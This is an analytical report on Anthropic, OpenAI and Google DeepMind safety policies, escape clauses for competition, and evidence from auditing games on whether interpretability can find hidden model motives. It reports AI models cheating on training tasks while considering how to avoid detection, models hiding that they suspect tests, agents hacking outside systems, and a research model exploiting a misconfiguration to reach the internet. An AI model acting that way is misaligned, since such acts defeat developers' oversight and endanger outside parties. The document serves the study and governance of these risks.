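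Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reproduced Nathan Calvin's complaints, quoted above, also treated the change as a question of trust. He asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people who acted on promises it was not going to keep, though he gave it some credit for announcing the change openly and in advance. Anthropic plausibly did benefit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that it has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he believes this pulls the whole industry towards safety. A recruit who chose Anthropic because of its promise to pause has a fair grievance.

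The defence and the complaint can both be right, since one concerns the text and the other concerns what people believed. But in February 2026 Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy rather than its escape clause. It did not claim that a rival had crossed a threshold with weaker safeguards, or lower its safeguards and turn to lobbying, as the footnote envisaged, and the power to amend had no such conditions attached. Even a carefully drafted escape clause restrains a company very little if the company can rewrite the whole policy whenever the clause does not apply.

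In Anthropic's defence, keeping a promise that no longer makes sense does harm, and revising it in public is the honest course. This is also an argument against making unilateral promises in the first place, and outsiders should now expect any developer's unilateral promise to last only as long as the developer agrees with it.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

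Anthropic's safety policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and interpretability appears in the company's plans. Once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, making meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability. It sets no standard for the tools to meet and does not promise to stop anything if they prove inadequate. For the industry, it recommends that a developer at this stage make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic thinks this argument should meet very high standards of evidence, because AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence and might be able to manipulate it. A developer could well need interpretability to argue this convincingly, but Anthropic does not list it among the likely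 measures.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades itself against them. It could include an interpretability target, but it describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. It will try not to make them less ambitious just because it has missed them.

Two promises to delay remain, in an appendix on competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It can conclude this if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also do so if two years' progress is happening in one, plausibly in large part because of automation, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow roughly 81-fold in a year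 at that doubled rate.

One of the appendix's three scenarios, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when the company has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The promise lapses when, in the company's words, "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

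This scenario is much easier to leave than to enter, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about every competitor before the duty begins, but the duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a lead. Anthropic does not say how long a significant lead is or what it means by "soon." In Carlsmith's terms, this is a promise to burn a lead but not to drop out of the race.

The scenario called "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or with such models on the way, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall approach to reducing risk, as far as it can tell what that is, and to delay until it does. This is close to a reciprocal commitment not to undercut careful rivals, which is useful in an assurance game. But the promise is fragile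 because it applies only if all of these competitors can make such arguments. If two of three rivals with highly capable models can show that theirs are safe and the third cannot, Anthropic has no obligation to the two careful rivals under this scenario.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter article, discusses an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did too. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down. The same objection applies here, but it is a little too strong, because if only two or three developers are near the threshold, all of them might plausibly be careful at once.

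"General upleveling" covers a single improvement by a single competitor. If a rival adopts a measure that reduces the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. For example, if a rival built an interpretability audit that reliably exposes hidden aims and published the method, Anthropic would have to try to do as well. This is probably the most likely way for interpretability to create a duty under the appendix, but Anthropic would not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

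Many situations fall outside all three scenarios, including the one that matters most here. If Anthropic is level with its rivals, or only slightly ahead, and at least one of them is careless, the appendix does not require it to wait. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and it added in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. Amodei goes further, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These are statements about the company's intentions, and it would be free to pause even if it had no policy.

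### Going ahead because others will

When Anthropic goes ahead without a pause, it has to justify the decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its precautions, and explain why the benefits justify it. It may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers already pose. If it concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies even partly on that argument, it has to cover four more things:

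- what it knows about how its present and future models and precautions compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk;
- the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust to choose some of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the Board and the Trust must approve the report.

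This procedure is better than the old footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards without the Trust's explicit approval. Anthropic now has to publish its reasons, and it cannot call its own models safe merely because a rival's are worse. But the footnote was an exception to a rule that otherwise required Anthropic to stop, whereas now Anthropic can continue if its justification satisfies the two bodies.

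Relying "partly" on marginal risk triggers the four extra accounts, while giving it a "major role" triggers the votes. Someone has to decide which description fits a report, and the policy gives judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the votes would limit.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer produces or releases a system with dangerous capabilities at OpenAI's High or Critical level, without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

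These tests are stricter than Anthropic's footnote in two ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could act if it expected a rival to pass a threshold soon. OpenAI also has to stay more protective than the rival, which should prevent companies from successively lowering their safeguards to match one another. For an interpretability condition, though, this requirement would set a very low minimum. If the rival does not use interpretability at all, OpenAI could replace a strict pass mark with a token inspection and still be more protective on this point.

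The clause mostly covers safeguards on a finished model, not the decision to train one. The exception is the Critical level, where the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so the four tests are best read as its 2025 policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has no comparable set of tests. The company observes that some precautions benefit society much less if only one developer takes them, and it recommends these for the industry as a whole. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It has the most freedom of the three developers because it does not specify what a rival would have to do, or what it would publish if it changed course. It was open about this a year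 before Anthropic reached much the same position.

### A rival two months behind, then level

Suppose a developer has trained a highly capable model and promised not to build a larger one until its interpretability tools pass a test, and the tools fail. Its closest rival, which has no such test, is two months behind in January and has caught up by March. None of the real policies contains this condition, so the table shows how each would apply if the developer had added it, with a failed test treated as a failure to show that the model is safe.

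| Policy | Rival two months behind | Rival level |
|---|---|---|
| RSP, 2023 | The developer waits | It still waits, unless there is an extreme emergency |
| RSP, October 2024 to February 2026 | It waits, unless it judges that the rival is about to cross the threshold and poses a serious risk | It may lower its standard if it judges the rival a serious risk, admits the danger and lobbies for regulation |
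| RSP, July 2026 | It waits only if it has clear evidence that the rival will not catch up soon | It may go ahead, with approval from the Board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It waits | It may lower its standard if it passes the four tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may wait or not, depending on what others adopt | The same |

The developer would still have to wait in March only under the 2023 policy. Under the current RSP, it might not have to wait even in January, since a rival two months behind will "soon" have such a model on any ordinary reading of the word. On a generous reading of the policy, the two-month lead would count as significant and the developer would have to use it. It would then wait at most two months, while Amodei expected interpretability to need years.

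A developer may not know how large its lead is. Estimates of Anthropic's lead in 2026 differ widely. CA23 expected it to be less than a month, while Tech Trenches quotes Amodei describing a "several-month model lead" that Anthropic partly gave up by holding back a model in the spring. Both could be right for different dates or ways of measuring. If a commitment to pause lasts only as long as the company has a "significant lead", the choice between these figures might decide whether it has to stop.

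The result changes if the rival is careful. Suppose the rival arrives in March with a model that has passed an interpretability audit, and no other competitor has a highly capable model. If the rival's argument for safety is strong overall, the scenario about competitors with strong safety measures applies, and the developer has to delay until it has matched the rival's approach to risk. So the current RSP would bind Anthropic most tightly when it had fallen behind on safety and nobody was racing it recklessly. An interpretability condition is of most interest in the opposite situation, when the developer is ahead on safety and its rivals are reckless.

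### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's RSP includes several checks that would make it awkward to break a promise quietly. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and can choose between recipients. The Board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and the company promises to protect the people who make them. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance did, but Anthropic said it changed this because some material is sensitive and the company has grown.

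About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. The firm would check whether the company wrote a Risk Report and sent it to the right people, but not whether going ahead was wise.

Anthropic must also have outside experts review the substance of a report if it covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions, or if the Trust requests a review. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The two bodies could therefore approve a report before they have read the review. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review come first.

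The people who make the decision do not have the same independence. The Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and he and Amodei are both co-founders of the company. They presumably own large stakes in the company, which floated its shares in November 2026, and a long wait would be expensive for them, even if they are entirely sincere about safety. The Trust is the closest thing in the policy to the independent delegate described in the previous section.

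The Trust can refuse to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but it cannot veto a change to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. If the Trust blocked a report because an interpretability test had failed, the Board could remove the test from the policy, and the trustees' recourse would be their influence over who sits on the Board. Anthropic also does not have to give advance notice of a change. It must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 that day. Employees who might have publicly opposed the loss of the pause commitment had no time to do so before the change took effect.

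Not all amendments weaken the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company is considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. A company could use the same process to make its interpretability condition harder to remove, for instance by requiring the Trust's consent and six months' notice for any change. Anthropic has not done this for any of its commitments.

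### Who can check the facts about competitors

Each of these clauses depends on facts that other companies guard closely. Anthropic needs to know whether a rival will soon have a highly capable model, and whether the rival could make a strong argument that the model is safe. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, and can often tell quickly whether its filters are weak, but they cannot test one that exists only inside a company or see how well a competitor understands its own models. Anthropic concedes in its appendix on competitors that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

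Anthropic has had difficulty measuring its own progress, so that judgement is likely to be rough. The company has repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated research, which determines whether a model counts as highly capable. In February 2026, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, Anthropic had decided not to count cases in which AI greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down by as much. For example, if AI doubled the pace and a chip shortage halved it again, the threshold would not be crossed. The company explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

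METR then reviewed the company's assessment with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the call was close. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers on both sides still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

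On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, the company judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Together they make it hard to tell whether Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, as the "in the lead" scenario requires. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

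Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. A company that can miss this with all its own data is poorly placed to promise that it will stop when it has clear evidence about another developer's acceleration.

An outside assessor could in principle settle these questions, and METR has come closest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's account of the access Anthropic gave METR, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. According to NDTV, METR worked on the data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

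Readers can check little of this for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right trade-off. He may well be right, since a public account of why research is speeding up would help other developers speed up too. But if so, competition is the reason for both the escape clauses and the secrecy that prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone has used them properly.

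METR saw one company's data, at that company's invitation. To find out whether Anthropic has a significant lead, an assessor would need similar access to its rivals at about the same time and a way to compare the results without passing secrets between companies. Embedded evaluators could eventually do this if several companies admitted them and let them share conclusions.

Tech Trenches raises a related problem about the pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the run begin. The article accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Securities law gives outsiders some assurance about how a listed company describes its own past actions, but much less about its judgement of a rival's progress, which it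 can get wrong in good faith.

Under the current RSP, uncertainty about rivals favours going ahead. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that it is well in front, or strong evidence that every serious competitor is careful. When rivals' positions are unclear, as they ordinarily are, it will have neither. Anthropic could instead have committed to wait unless it had clear evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. It could still have gone ahead in that case, but it would have had to show its Board and the Trust that such a rival existed.

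## What experiments show about how long the wait for interpretability would be

Nobody has directly measured whether a developer with an interpretability condition would wait months or years. The closest evidence comes from auditing games, which work much like the planted-fault test in the opening section's invented clause.

### The 2025 game and what its winners relied on

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, and Amodei cited it in his essay on interpretability. They gave Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, a secret motive to get high scores from the automated scorer that grades a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that such scorers supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a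 doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the motive and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Three of the four teams succeeded, but this is weak evidence that interpretability is close to the nine in ten that the invented clause demands. The teams were all looking for the same fault, and later work suggests that interpretability contributed less than the result implies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with sparse autoencoders trained on the same data as the model, but failed with autoencoders trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoders may therefore have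 worked largely as a way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

A developer has its own training data, so a good way to search that data for the source of a fault is useful. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data behind a real fault might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. A developer would want an interpretability condition mainly for such faults.

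### A better tool with a low success rate

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported on the same game, played without access to the training data. They used a new tool, a natural language autoencoder, to explain a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The tool consists of two more copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. An explanation good enough to rebuild from should contain much of the activation's information, and the rebuilt versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

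An AI auditor with this tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference.

This is real progress, since earlier tools had not reliably found the motive without the training data, but there are reasons to discount it a little. The researchers extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is sensible but favours a tool that reads internals. They also read the model at a layer where earlier work had already located signs of the motive. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its output did not mention the motive at all. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

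A developer could compensate for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds 12% to 15% of the time and the attempts are independent, it needs between 15 and 19 of them for a 90% chance that at least one is right. It would then have to pick out the right report from more than a dozen wrong ones. In a game, the organisers can tell which report is right because they planted the fault. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique from October 2026, notes that nobody has such an answer key for a production model. The developer could show that its tools find planted faults, but it would have to assume that they find natural ones about as well.

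### Tests in which looking inside added little

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and passed if any was right.

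The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it to three or four points below chat alone on models with the strongest training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than about two points. That is a bad sign for a developer waiting for interpretability, because the models it worries about most are the ones that hide things well.

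Part of the failure came from the agent itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. It was sometimes distracted by noisy output, and sometimes saw the right clue but failed to interpret it. For example, sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that human auditors have used these tools successfully, while AI agents struggle to turn the output into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might do much better with the same tools.

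Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether interpretability tools reveal anything that skilled questioning of a model would not. They trained 720 copies of a very small model to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in each case. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, given facts such as the level of oversight. Some copies explained their rule honestly, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently gave a false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

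When the models were honest, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient attribution, which measures how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The dishonest case is the reason for an interpretability condition, so a gain of 3 to 5 points is disappointing. Zhong and colleagues also think their tiny models and simple rules made the test a favourable one, and that methods that struggle here are unlikely to work in a real audit.

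Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its expectations. In 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. It later shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more pragmatic work on particular safety problems.

A tool's usefulness also varies with the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that handle clinical questions. All three interpretability methods tested helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but one lowered the agent's score by 0.21 when the bias concerned age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether gains in these auditing games carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted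 faults may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves concentrated traces. If so, a developer that passed the test in the invented clause could still miss most natural faults.

### What Anthropic has done with the tools

Anthropic already uses interpretability to find problems in its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Written explanations from the interpretability work suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

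The tools have also shown how much behavioural tests can miss. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected a test, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use by consenting customers. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two versions of the model that Anthropic released in November voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Interpretability is therefore becoming more necessary as models improve, but this does not show that it is keeping up.

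So far, Anthropic has used interpretability to diagnose particular problems, not to certify that a model has none. One of its tools writes explanations of a model's activations, and these can be wrong. One explanation described a passage about a white jacket that was not in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't catch an invented claim about the model's reasoning that way, so they look for recurring themes in the explanations and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training two more copies of the model and generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

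Interpretability also plays a modest part in Anthropic's formal case for safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for believing that the company's models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. One of them is the company's alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of interpretability findings.

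### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not list the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, either as on schedule or as abandoned. The nearest equivalent was a smaller goal. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to try, by 1 October, to use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to the archived text in *Previous goals*, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of its plan for alignment assessments, but high confidence in the other parts. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

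On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It wrote that interpretability was now an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It did not say whether interpretability had added meaningful signal, though the evidence on unspoken suspicion suggests it sometimes had. Anthropic has not replaced the goal and is still considering which goals work best for alignment.

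Reliably detecting most problems is a much higher standard than adding some signal, and the published experiments do not come near it. Anthropic therefore looks very unlikely to meet the 2027 goal unless it has much better tools that it has not described. Meanwhile, the company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Whether a pause would speed the research

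AI may let researchers get more done during a pause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

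The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas and each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. A more serious limitation is that the method requires a score that the agents can improve. Chen and colleagues distinguish their ten faults from problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is close to what interpretability is for. They also expect harder faults to show up only in runs lasting days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

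If an interpretability condition had a pass mark based on the share of planted faults that the tools find, agents could start improving that score on the first day of a pause. But Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised, so the agents might well produce tools that are good at finding planted faults and little else. Zhong and colleagues ran an automated search for better interpretability methods, with 78 experiments over about 25 hours, and found only modest improvements on gradient attribution. One day's search on one benchmark is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that automation would quickly shorten the wait.

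Anthropic's objection that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research concerns access to models as well as money and staff. Natural language autoencoders are built from copies of the model under study, so a company cannot use them on a rival's private model. Some faults may first appear in models that the paused company does not have. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are new at the frontier, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists the possibility that models' tendencies change suddenly with scale.

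However, a company that stops scaling keeps the models it already has. Under the invented clause, its tools have to work on its current model, so it would have everything it needed to try. When Amodei urged academics to join the field, he wrote that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources. The experiments support this, since the 2025 game used a small commercial model and Zhong and colleagues used one far smaller. Anthropic's worry that interpretability might take longer than a release schedule allows also suggests that its researchers lack time with each model rather than models to study, and a pause would give them more time.

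The objection is therefore weak at the start of a pause and grows stronger each year. After one year, the company would probably still be studying the kind of model that matters, but after eight years its tools might work perfectly on models that hardly anyone used.

### A range for the wait

The only available range for the wait comes from Amodei. If Anthropic somehow met its 2027 goal, the wait from the end of 2026 would be about a year at most. Amodei's bet is that a full scan will arrive between 2030 and 2035, roughly three and a half to eight and a half years away. Most of the range from one year to eight and a half is far longer than any estimate of a single company's lead.

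The basis for this range is very weak. Both ends come from one essay by a chief executive, Amodei, and they describe different standards. He based his bet on the recent pace of discovery, not on a measured rate. Later experiments don't provide a rate either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different auditor from the earlier study of the same game and warn that the results are not directly comparable, so the two studies can't be used to estimate how fast interpretability is improving.

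The evidence from 2026 makes the short end of the range look improbable, because the best published tool finds one planted motive in a small model about one time in seven. The evidence is less conclusive about the long end. Automated research could bring the date forward by years if someone finds a good way to score interpretability. The date could also slip past 2035 if models improve at hiding their aims faster than researchers improve at finding them. Amodei allows for that possibility in his bet but doesn't put a number on it.

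## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026

Waiting for interpretability to catch up would probably delay a developer by a year or more. Among the training delays of stated length that frontier developers announced in 2026, the longest appears to be Anthropic's, at six weeks or more. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work to close security holes, to improve monitoring and alignment, or to keep a risky model away from the public, and none of the year's pauses depended on interpretability.

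The table lists the six main cases. Several involve reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and what continued | Length | Outside confirmation | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Company judged the model too dangerous for the public | General release stopped; sales of other Claude models continued | February to June | Anyone could see that the model was not on general sale | Closed part of Anthropic's lead, by Amodei's account |
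| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that a coming model had critical hacking ability | RL on models meant for release and the largest planned run stopped; smaller runs and safety work continued | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | None for the dates | Anthropic paused some of its own training |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Break-ins by its models during security tests | Riskier RL environments and some security tests stopped | Several weeks | None for the dates; METR was to review the incidents | OpenAI also paused |
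| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models stopped; security work continued | 11 days | None for the dates; outside evaluators had not verified its security fixes | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | One release stopped; other models continued | Open-ended | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale | Google released Gemini 4 models |
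| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident, according to the company | Start of the next flagship's pretraining moved; releases and other research continued | At least six weeks, November to January | A share prospectus, but no independent check of the dates | Google released Gemini 4 models |

### Keeping a finished model from the public

Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches, and in April called the model too dangerous for the public. Customers could still buy other new models. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in February, and Opus 4.7 was in use by May.

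This is the easiest of the six cases to confirm, though outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos was ready for sale in February. It is also the only one in which the head of a company has roughly estimated how much ground it lost. Amodei said in October, while defending the company's record, that it had lost part of a lead of several months. Nobody independent appears to have checked his estimate.

Four months is a long time for a company to go without selling its best model, but holding back a release does not slow scaling, because the company can train larger models in the meantime. The delay would not count as waiting under the invented clause in the opening section. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself also has to guard it, and Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

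### Two companies pause in the summer

OpenAI explained in its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it slowed down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. It paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had already stopped running frontier models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet, and it then decided task by task which could restart. It moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first.

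OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned. Of the events of 2026, this comes closest in form to an interpretability condition, because OpenAI would not go ahead with the larger run until it had learned enough from the smaller ones. However, it did not say in the post what evidence would be enough, and it judged the evidence itself. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

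Some of the new safeguards do monitor the model's internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring begins with activation classifiers, which read this activity at every word or word fragment the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

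These detectors are closer to the simple probes Google DeepMind found useful than to the full scan Amodei hopes for. They can flag the kinds of behaviour engineers already know to look for, but they don't explain why a model behaves as it does. A company could therefore truthfully say that it inspects its models' internals while understanding very little about them.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a halt of several weeks to the training of unreleased models. It followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic described a narrower pause in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over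 Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company said it had suspended certain security evaluations and paused "higher-risk" RL environments, which are sets of simulated tasks on which a model practises. This narrower account is more likely to be accurate because securities law applies to it, and it suggests that ordinary training continued.

Ten days before Anthropic announced its pause, the journalist Alex Heath suggested three possible reasons why it had not slowed down as OpenAI had (Heath, 2026). Its alignment work might be further ahead, its unreleased models might be less capable, or it might be seeing warning signs it had not discussed. The third suggestion was at least partly right. The pause lasted several weeks and Anthropic announced it on 31 August, so it had very likely begun before Heath wrote.

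In the game-theoretic models, rivals can reward each other's restraint only if they can see it. In August, the two leading developers were probably holding back some training at the same time, and at least one had not told the public. Staff at the two companies may have known more, but there is no sign that either pause depended on the other. Nolan quotes a pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would act before a loss of control rather than after.

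### Eleven days and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a 23 October post in which the company said it had resumed RL training and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October.

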